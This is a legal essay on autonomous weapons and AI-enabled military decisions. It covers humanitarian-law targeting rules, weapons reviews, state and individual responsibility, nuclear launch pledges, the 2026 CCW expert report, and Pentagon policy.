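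A commander might send twenty such munitions over a town for three hours to attack enemy fighters. A man taking rifles from an army base is a lawful target while he does it if he is helping the enemy, but not if he is stealing them to sell. A soldier bending down with his gun may be surrendering or preparing to shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states regard it as an offer to surrender and others as a request to talk. A fighter can also become a protected person within a second if a bullet wounds him.

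Lieblich would call the mission unlawful whatever the munitions can do. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of munitions that can't recognise surrender or serious injury may amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Schmitt and Thurnher might well object too, because they hold that a weapon designed to attack people in cities is indiscriminate by nature unless it can tell civilians from combatants. A munition that detects only human shapes carrying long objects would not meet that requirement.

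The disagreement returns if the munition recognises surrender more often than human soldiers do. On the approach of Schmitt, Thurnher and Sassòli, using it could be lawful and even preferable. They could point out that artillery crews shell trenches without seeing whether anyone there is surrendering. Article 41 of the Protocol protects a person who "is recognized", or should be recognised in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so what an attacker must notice depends partly on what it can perceive.

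But the artillery crew's excuse, that it could not see a surrender, does not cover a munition that flies close enough to detect a man's hands. The ICRC also holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If the commander could have sent a drone with a video link, and its operator would have seen the surrender, sending a munition without a link may breach Article 57. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that an army that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then plead lack of time. If the enemy is jamming every link, however, the commander's remaining choices might be artillery, the munition or no attack, and the munition could be less dangerous to civilians than artillery.

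The limits she sets matter as much as the munition's accuracy. Over three hours, families leave their shelters to look for water and fighters decide to surrender. If she instead sent one munition for ten minutes against tanks outside the town, on a road that civilians had left, the case would be much more like the gun at sea.

### What a weapons review can establish

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers and engineers usually do this review together. The United States has no treaty duty under Article 36, but by 2013 its policy was to review autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

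Reviewers mainly assess whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) gives the example that a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian, while biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers. Reviewers check for specific bans, for unnecessary suffering, and for whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military objective and limit its effects. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They generally can't settle proportionality, because that depends on who is near the target at the time of the attack. Approving the munition as a type of weapon would therefore not settle whether using it over the town for three hours was lawful.

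Testing a munition is harder when its behaviour varies with its surroundings. If it makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%, or 100 mistakes in 10,000 encounters. That limit holds only if the trials resemble the places where the army will use the munition, and Human Rights Watch warns that data from one war may be a poor guide to another. The law also sets no acceptable error rate. Sassòli's proposal to agree on standards for comparing machines with people would help, but someone would first have to measure how often soldiers make mistakes.

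If software continues to learn after approval, the weapon in the field may no longer behave as it did when reviewers tested it. The ICRC thinks that a weapon whose targeting can change unpredictably during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It also says that states must review a weapon again whenever learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. An army could meet that requirement by freezing the software before each deployment and reviewing every update, but the software could then not adapt during a battle.

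## Who answers when a machine-made decision goes wrong

International law can hold states and individuals separately responsible for a wrong. A state that breaks an obligation must stop, make good the harm and, where the circumstances call for it, guarantee that it won't happen again. A person who commits an international crime can go to prison. One incident can lead to either or both. Machine-made decisions cause few problems for the rules on states but serious ones for the rules on individuals, because a criminal court has to establish what somebody intended or knew.

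### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) gives the general rules on state responsibility in a set of articles with a commentary. Lawyers generally regard the articles as customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

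Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, to the state, so it applies when a navy operates an AI system. Article 5 covers outside bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs border checks. Under Article 7, the state is still responsible if an organ or empowered body exceeds its authority or disobeys orders, as long as it was acting in an official capacity.

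Article 8 covers anyone else who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and it is much harder to satisfy. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) points out that in the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice did not consider it enough that the United States had financed, organised and equipped the rebels and helped select their targets. A government that gives targeting software to a foreign militia might therefore not be responsible for the militia's strikes, though it would be responsible for its own army's use of the same program.

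The Commission's commentary distinguishes attributing a wrong to a state from deciding who may bind it by treaty. A state can be responsible for what a machine does even if the machine has no authority to represent it. For example, if customs software charges a duty that a trade treaty forbids, the state has broken the treaty, although the software could not have signed it.

### "A human being or group"

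In its commentary on Article 2, the Commission wrote that an act of the state must involve "some action or omission by a ...". Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for acts by "persons forming part of its armed forces". The Commission relied on this provision in a passage reprinted in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*.

A supporter of the human-agency requirement could use this language to argue that a decision no human made can't be an act of the state, so states must leave such decisions to humans. A defence minister could use the same language to argue that her country owes nothing for a missile strike because no human fired the missile.

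The commentary is too weak a basis for the supporter's argument. The Commission said at the outset that its articles cover only the general conditions and consequences of responsibility, and do not define states' obligations. A duty to keep people in charge of certain decisions would be one of those obligations, so it has to come from another source. The Commission was also making only the familiar point that a state cannot act by itself, and was not comparing people with machines.

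The minister's argument would reward governments for removing people from their decisions, as would an intention requirement in Article 2(4). It also overlooks the word "omission". People bought the system, switched it on, and did not stop it.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* argues that Article 4 is enough to settle attribution, because if a state's own organ fields the system, the conduct is the state's, regardless of what carried out the individual action. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* takes the same view. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, finds this argument incomplete. She treats human conduct as a precondition for attribution, and the conduct of a crew member who has no real influence over what a system does may not meet it. She therefore looks for the human conduct elsewhere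 and distinguishes four situations.

1. An operator uses AI as a visual aid and can also see the target directly. The operator's own acts are the basis for attribution.
2. An air defence system fires automatically once it is active. The relevant conduct is that of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits.
3. An operator formally approves the system's recommendations. Attribution may rest on the operator or on the officials who adopted the system, depending on how much control the operator really had.
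4. A future system develops beyond human control, and its link to any human act is too weak. The state might still answer under Article 8, with the AI treated as an agent acting under its direction.

Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, because the relevant human conduct has moved from operators to decision-makers. Her fourth situation fits awkwardly with her claim that people can "always" trace such wrongs back to human choices. She is uneasy about her own solution because it treats software as an independent agent. The solution also has a technical weakness. Article 7 expressly covers disobedience by organs and empowered bodies, but not by the agents that Article 8 describes, so a machine that acted against its instructions would be a difficult case. It would be simpler to treat a navy's weapons as part of how the navy acts.

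The two approaches give the same answer in nearly every realistic case, but they could differ if a system did something nobody could have foreseen. If the machine's strike is itself the navy's conduct, foreseeability doesn't affect attribution. If the state's act is the earlier decision to deploy, a lawyer also has to show that this decision caused the strike.

### Three accidents at sea

Once an act is attributed to a state, whether it was wrongful may depend on how careful the state was, particularly if it attacked in the mistaken belief that it was defending itself. Lawyers disagree about whether such mistakes are excused, as they did over Iran Air Flight 655. A strict reading of Article 51 excuses none of them, while a lenient one excuses those that are honest and reasonable. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, also judges a defending state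 by the information it had at the time.

There is little state practice on this question, but states seem most likely to accept a standard that requires a government to act in good faith and as a reasonable state would. With an automated system, the government takes most of the relevant care long before the system fires. The three examples below are accidents involving armed underwater drones that stay at sea indefinitely and fire when they detect an attack.

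In the first accident, faulty software causes state A's drones to mistake two foreign warships for attackers and sink both. The ships were passing peacefully through A's coastal waters, as the law of the sea allows. On the strict reading, A has broken Article 2(4). On the lenient reading, it may not have, if it trained the drones on enough good data, tested them under realistic conditions and reviewed them properly. A should have to prove this, because it holds the records. Even a state with a good excuse might owe compensation, since the Commission's articles leave that question open. A reasonable state would switch off the remaining drones and test them again.

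In the second scenario, state B secretly corrupts A's training data. A's drones mistake a cruise ship from state C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and they hit the ship and a naval operations centre in C. If B corrupted the data before A tested the drones, A probably should have noticed. If B got past reasonable security after the tests, A might plead *force majeure*, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. But a state can't rely on this excuse if it assumed the risk, and A chose to deploy armed drones even though AI systems are notoriously vulnerable to tampering.

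If B could foresee that the drones would fire, there is a strong argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise, it has probably only intervened unlawfully in A's affairs. As with the false alarm across a border, C should not respond with force if A promptly explains the error, which might require A to hand over its technical records.

In the third accident, no software fails. A's drones meet B's drones just outside A's territorial sea and move closer to examine them with sonar. B's drones jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones treat the shots as an attack and sink them. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, so A may not have broken Article 2(4). B can say it was defending itself. A decade ago, both might have pleaded *force majeure*. Now that more navies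 use such drones, both governments should have expected the encounter and were probably unreasonable not to test for it.

A reasonable state might therefore have to take more care with these systems than with ordinary weapons. It could insist on very high reliability, hire hackers to attack the system, and run it against a rival system before sending it to sea. If governments think ordinary reasonableness doesn't require this much, they could adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution" for machines that can start a war. These checks would very likely have prevented all three accidents. But a government could meet both standards through careful engineering, without having a person approve each launch.

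### Responsibility for carelessness

A state can also answer for failing to prevent harm, even if the harmful act was not its own. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The United Kingdom never proved who had laid them. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships.

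A state must take reasonable steps to stop acts that violate other states' rights if it knows, or should know, that they come from its territory. Coco and Dias (2024) apply this principle to AI in *'Handle with Care'*, arguing that AI's tendency to fail in situations outside its training is so well documented that a state may be presumed to know of the danger. Suppose a bank's automated cyber defence strikes back at a suspected hacker and shuts down a hospital abroad. The bank is not a state organ, but its government may still be responsible if it knew that banks were using such systems and did nothing.

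Coco and Dias also rely on the no-harm principle, which requires states to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment across their borders. A known risk triggers this duty, even if it is only a low probability of disaster, and governments must keep up with scientific developments. Some lawyers doubt that the principle extends beyond environmental damage, but Coco and Dias reply that its origins include disputes about weapons and hostile propaganda.

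How early this responsibility begins is less clear. Boutin argues that a state can breach its duties while it is still developing or buying a system, before anyone is hurt, and that it must stop or redesign a system that can't comply with the law. One of the duties Boutin relies on is the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, which Coco and Dias think a state breaches only once a violation has occurred. If they are right, a neighbouring state that learns of a badly tested system may have to wait for a violation before it can complain under that rule. It could complain sooner if the other state had skipped a compulsory weapons review, because skipping the review is a breach even if no one is harmed.

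Coco and Dias recommend human involvement as a precaution, along with impact assessments, testing and continued oversight. Due diligence could therefore require a person to approve certain decisions, but only where this approval would be a reasonable way to reduce the danger.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or been aware that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". The ICC's judges have interpreted this strictly, so knowingly taking a risk is generally not enough.

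*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) tests the rules on hypothetical cases. In one, a cyber specialist corrupts an enemy's targeting system so that it will bomb hospitals. He is liable even though he used a machine, because he intends the deaths. In another, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although she knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, so she could be guilty under its approach. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show that she was practically certain of the result.

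Statistics make this harder to apply. Suppose tests show that a weapon wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter in 1% of its strikes, and a general orders 500 strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and she should expect about five. She is practically certain that the weapon will hit some civilians by mistake, but 99% confident that any given strike won't. A prosecutor could argue that the deaths will occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that every commander in a long war knows some strikes will go wrong, and that knowing this is not the same as directing an attack at civilians. The defence probably has the better argument at an error rate of 1%, but its argument would be hard to believe at 60%.

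Lawyers have looked for ways to treat the machine as a go-between. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* explains the doctrine of innocent agency with the example of a woman who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put it in his father's tea. The woman is guilty of murder, and the boy is innocent. Coco sees no need for the doctrine because an AI system is itself an instrument, not a person used as one, so whoever uses it commits the crime directly. Even if the doctrine applies, it can be used only against someone who has the necessary intent.

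### Commanders and their machines

Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires less to convict a military commander. She can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the article seems ideal for prosecuting a general whose machine runs out of control.

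Command responsibility is hard to apply to a machine's decision because it requires that somebody else first committed a crime. Human Rights Watch, in *Mind The Gap*, its 2015 report on "killer robots", lists the existence of a crime as the first element, before knowledge, effective control and the duty to prevent or punish. A machine can't have criminal intent, so on the usual view it can't commit the crime for which its commander would answer. The commander can't punish a machine either. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a fast system may also give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

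After the first accident, a commander has a warning, but the law may discourage her from investigating. Kwik, writing in International Law Studies, models how a user's state of mind changes after an incident, depending on whether the user pursues an inquiry. He finds a perverse incentive not to investigate, since AI is unpredictable enough that users can remain ignorant of the risk even after civilians have died. A commander who investigates learns facts that could later be used to convict her.

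*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2025) proposes that judges adapt the existing rules by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". This would bring machines within command responsibility, but a court would still have to explain how a subordinate without a mind had committed a crime. *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption that would shift the burden of evidence to superiors. That makes practical sense because the army has the data. However, Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects an accused person from any reversal of the burden of proof, so states might have to amend the Statute first.

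### If the system launched the war

Starting an illegal war is a separate crime, called the crime of aggression. Article 8 *bis* defines it as planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression that is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Only a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action can commit it. That includes presidents and perhaps the highest generals, but not the engineer who wrote the software or the officer on watch.

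Suppose an air defence system mistakes geese for rockets and kills 40 soldiers at a base across the border. The president had let the military run it in automatic mode. She was still in a position to control the state's military action, even though she left the decision to software, because the definition of aggression depends on her power and not on whether she used it. But under Article 30 she is almost certainly not guilty of aggression, because she didn't intend to attack a peaceful neighbour and didn't know that the system would.

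The killings would not be a war crime either, because soldiers at a base are lawful targets under humanitarian law even when the war itself is illegal. The ICC could therefore convict nobody for the 40 deaths, although the state had no right to cause them. A national court might punish the engineer or the officer on watch for neglect of duty, if the government wanted to prosecute its own people.

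The result changes if the leaders chose an unlawful trigger. Suppose the president and her chief of staff approve a system that will bomb the neighbour's bases as soon as it forecasts an invasion within two years. They know that nobody has attacked and that no attack is imminent. If the system then launches a large campaign, they have planned and prepared it, and the system has determined only the date. Both could be guilty of aggression, even if they were asleep when the campaign began. But the ICC can't try nationals of states outside the Rome Statute for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case.

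A leader who deploys a system she knows to be unreliable falls between these cases. She has been reckless with other people's lives, but Article 30 doesn't generally cover recklessness. Coco discusses Christine Carpenter's proposal to apply strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, to "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. He accepts that this would depart sharply from the traditional principles of international criminal law. Imprisoning people without proving fault is hard to defend, and a new offence of recklessly deploying an unreliable system would cover the worst cases while still requiring fault.

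### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. As *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains, we ordinarily hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it doesn't. Matthias argued that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict or control what such a machine will do, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control.

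In 2007 Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the problem to weapons that choose their own targets in war. He considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon, but objected to each. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the officer did not choose the target, and punishing the weapon would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow believed that fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

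A few lawyers would accept the option that Sparrow rejected. Swart (2023) argues in *Constructing “Electronic Liability” for International Crimes* that it should be possible to hold autonomous agents themselves liable. Coco replies that software lacks the awareness that guilt requires and can't experience punishment. Prosecuting the software might also draw attention away from the people who deployed it.

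A better reply is that people remain responsible for deploying a machine they can't predict. The officer chose to release a weapon that would select its own target, and its unpredictability is a reason to blame her more. This answers Sparrow when the danger was known. It doesn't help if the army tested the weapon thoroughly and it failed in a way nobody could have expected, but then there may be no blame to assign. We don't usually see a gap in responsibility when a well-maintained aircraft engine fails and the plane hits a house.

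The comparison with an engine is imperfect because an engine doesn't identify a family as enemy fighters and act on that conclusion. *War Torts* gives the examples of a destroyed village and a sunken cruise ship, which would look like war crimes although no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. If a soldier had done the same things on purpose, we would want a trial. As machines make more of these decisions, there may be more deaths for which nobody can be prosecuted, and criminal law will be less of a deterrent.

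Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts that nobody should be criminally liable without wilful human action. She would instead make the state pay for serious violations of humanitarian law, much as tort law makes a company pay for an accident. This would compensate victims and give governments a financial reason to test their weapons. States have not adopted such a regime, and victims would need a court that could hear their claims. The money would also come from taxpayers, and paying it wouldn't condemn anyone. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a state could satisfy every requirement of international responsibility without telling its parliament or public who had authorised the system.

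### Unlawful or only undesirable

No general rule allows states to act only where an individual could be punished for the result, so the lack of such an individual does not by itself make delegation unlawful. States have always been responsible for wrongs that were nobody's crime, such as a customs officer's honest mistake. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people who commit grave breaches, but that duty applies only when someone has committed one.

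Coco and Dias come closest to finding such a rule. They suggest that the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law might require states to apply that law in a way that leaves no accountability gap, including by holding people responsible for negligence. But a state could comply without ending delegation, by changing its criminal law, keeping proper records and naming the officers who answer for each system. This might change if a government used a machine precisely to keep its officials out of court, because that would be hard to reconcile with performing its obligations in good faith. The agreed principle that accountability cannot pass to machines also concerns who answers for a decision rather than who may make it.

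The gap therefore makes delegation undesirable, more so for some decisions than others. It hardly matters for treaties, because a minister who personally agrees to a bad tariff commits no crime either, and she can lose her job over software she chose to use. It matters most for the resort to force, where a leader's carelessness could start a war that kills thousands of soldiers, and she would probably not be criminally liable under the current Rome Statute.

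## What states have agreed to reserve to people

States could settle much of this by agreeing which decisions only people may make. They have come closest to doing so for decisions to launch nuclear weapons and to use weapons that choose their own targets. Most of their commitments are political, so a government that abandons one may lose trust and allies but breaks no law. No treaty in force expressly reserves either decision to people.

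### Nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the information on which leaders base those decisions. It would arguably break the pledge if early-warning software reported an incoming attack straight to the president and no analyst checked the radar data, even if the president still decided whether to launch.

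A state's promise can bind it without a treaty. The International Court of Justice, for example, held France to its 1974 statements that it would stop nuclear tests. The 2022 pledge is reasonably clear, and the governments that made it had the power to bind themselves this way, but it is more naturally read as a political commitment. The three governments presented it as a continuation of long-standing policy, and courts read doubtful promises narrowly. France was also facing two lawsuits over the tests it promised to stop, while the 2022 pledge did not arise from any such dispute.

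In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the information used to make that decision, and neither country can inspect the other's launch software. The understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly reached in November 2026 covers military decisions in general, but it calls only for human involvement, a weaker standard than human control.

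In its defence act of December 2024, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision guides officials but carries no penalty, and a later Congress can repeal it. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

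In autumn 2025 the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. More than a hundred states voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Such resolutions are only recommendations. The United States had promised something similar three years earlier, so its opposition suggests that a government can accept a limit as its own policy but refuse to let other states define it.

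### The Geneva text and its definition

States negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not settle what kind of instrument it would be. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft known as the rolling text and revised it after each round of talks. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026.

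The report is not legally binding. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Portugal's delegate said the day before that the experts were not negotiating a treaty or developing new law, and that France's delegate made a similar point. Both supported the text. The report is valuable because it shows what 128 states were willing to say together, and because later negotiations may use it.

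Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without an operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said a few hours before the adoption that he understood this definition to depend on what a system can do. The experts had rejected proposals to define such systems by their purpose or primary function. A drone that can attack on its own therefore counts even if its maker expected a pilot to fly it.

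He also explained how a commander's choice of targets affects whether a system meets the definition. If she tells the system to attack a particular formation she has identified, she has chosen a "specific group of targets", and the system seems to fall outside the definition. It falls inside if she tells it to attack tanks and it works out which objects are tanks. The distinction depends roughly on what an order leaves the machine to judge, and in that respect the definition is sensible.

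The distinction can be difficult to apply. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. It flew without any link to its operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering, whom nobody had selected as targets. If the operators had picked out the tanks at that one station, they had arguably chosen a specific group of targets, and the drone might not be a lethal autonomous weapon. If they had only trained it to recognize propane tanks, it probably was one.

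In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari criticises a different part of the definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon could not work without it. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning in words that delegations were less likely to interpret in different ways. Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon.

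If paragraph 25 is read literally, the weapons reviews required by Additional Protocol I might have to cover radars and data-processing software merely because these could contribute to an autonomous attack. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the experts intended it. An army would probably answer that it already reviews each weapon together with whatever guides it. That answer works for a missile with its own radar, but less well for a cloud service that supports fifty different weapons.

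### What the experts took out

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was considerably more demanding than the report the experts adopted nine months later. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compared the adopted report with a draft from June 2026 and found many of the draft's safeguards missing from the adopted report. Most of these safeguards had also been in the December version.

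| Draft of December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use of a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires | Gone |
| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Gone |
| Limits on how many engagements a weapon may carry out on its own | Gone |
| A legal check on modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects or attacks targets | Gone |
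| Use restricted to military objects | Gone by the July draft |
| "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

The clause about effects had seemed secure, and in August the ICRC had called it essential because it applied the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks to autonomous weapons. On 2 September Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States thought the clause duplicated another one, under which states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria's delegate replied that the clause had long been in the text without any delegation questioning it, and that it fully reflected existing obligations.

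The clause required only that effects be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL", so it would not have demanded more foresight than the law already does. Israel is right that war is full of surprises, but the law already allows for this by judging attackers by what they could reasonably expect. Indiscriminate attacks remain unlawful without the clause, but states lost an agreed statement that a weapon can be illegal to use because nobody knows what it will do.

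The clause on making and acquiring weapons was removed for a different reason. The Chair explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which sounded like treaty language. Replacing it with "should" would have risked weakening duties that states already have, so he took out the whole paragraph and suggested that states might return to it in future negotiations.

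The June draft also required states to ensure that a weapon's operation was sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what some of these words meant. A University of Nottingham representative replied that AI and robotics engineers already used them, and offered definitions, such as defining traceability as recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct the system's inputs, outputs and actions. Turkey argued that nobody could expect absolute predictability from a learning system. Pakistan answered that it was not asking for that, only for a predictable system.

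None of the four terms is in the final report, according to 한겨레21. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the Chair told a preparatory meeting the report still includes a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". This is a lower standard, because a commander can understand in general what a munition will do without having a log that would let an investigator reconstruct why it hit a particular house.

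Even before the September session, the July draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer included the restriction to military targets, two further safeguards that the ICRC wanted. The ICRC argued that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces and criminals as well as armies. After the adoption, Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome fell well below its expectations, but it still joined the consensus. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

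### Whether "human" applies to control

The order of the words "human", "judgement" and "control" bears directly on the human-agency requirement. Pakistan explained in 2025 that, in the original phrase, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Human control is the power to act on those judgements by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

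In "control and human judgement", "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Portugal, Pakistan and others worried that a machine could then supply the control. A state might say that a drone's own software controls where and when it attacks, while a human exercised judgement by approving the mission. "Human" can still be read as describing both nouns, but the new order makes it easier to argue that it describes only "judgement".

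The December draft also contained the clearest support for the human-agency requirement in any text from these talks. It included a call for states to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human", in particular of the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The Chair's summary of the adopted report does not repeat that phrase, but refers more generally to a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and to measures for exercising them.

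Even the December wording would not have settled whether a person must judge each attack. It came in a list of things that states "should" do, and it did not specify when the human must make the assessment. An officer who assessed a whole three-hour mission before launch could claim to have complied, as could one who assessed every target. The clause would have ruled out systems in which no human considered the law at any stage, but few governments openly defend such systems.

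It is also unclear how much remains of the December draft's rule that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. 한겨레21 lists the June version of this rule among the deletions. On the last evening, however, Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph 36(d), which it understood to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. The experts may have removed the rule in the final hours or replaced it with something weaker.

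The December draft provided that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons, because responsibility cannot pass to machines. The Chair said that the adopted report also has measures on responsibility and accountability. But it is hard to determine what counts as a person's decision. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the operators are responsible for launching the drone at the tanks, but it is much less clear that they are individually responsible for three deaths they didn't choose.

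Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds that the report does not close this gap. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but once the enemy jams a drone's signal, only what people did before the launch matters. Nobody may be able to verify afterwards what the drone detected. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. This omission is understandable because the report is about the obligations of states, which can regulate their own companies, but victims may have nobody else to pursue if the state refuses to pay.

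### Turkey's understanding

Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey understands the word "must" in the text to restate whatever duties each state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it declined to accept that these formulations reflect customary law. It also opposes using the experts' work as a basis for a binding treaty.

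Someone might later cite the report, and the consensus of 128 states, as evidence that those states accept human judgement as a legal duty. Such acceptance is one of the two things a customary rule needs. Turkey has already answered that argument with its statement, and Portugal and France have done so less directly by describing the text as something other than law. Turkey's statement is not a reservation, because there is no treaty to make a reservation to.

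The report cannot create a requirement for human judgement, but if humanitarian law already contains one, as the ICRC maintains, the report gives some idea of how states understand it. Turkey's statement doesn't settle whether the requirement exists, because a state can deny that a text goes beyond existing law without saying what that law requires.

### American policy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The appropriate level can therefore vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander who launches a munition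 that finds its own targets may still comply.

The directive makes no promise to other states, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. It also depends on a disputed definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wrote in July that the drive to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favoured updating the existing definitions. The American formula omits the word "control", which may help to explain the new word order in Geneva. The phrase "control and human judgement" keeps "human" next to "judgement", the noun that the United States has preferred for over a decade.

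In early 2026 the Pentagon also quarrelled with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who sets such limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court in March.

A company's terms of use are not international law, and another supplier may offer different ones. The effect of the Pentagon's wording, "any lawful purpose", depends on what the law requires. If humanitarian law already forbids attacks that no person has assessed, that wording excludes them and Anthropic's limit adds little. Otherwise, the contract may have restricted the systems concerned more strictly than anything states had agreed.

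### The November 2026 conference

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, consider and endorse their text, without prejudice to later discussions. They also recommended that the conference decide by consensus how the group should continue.

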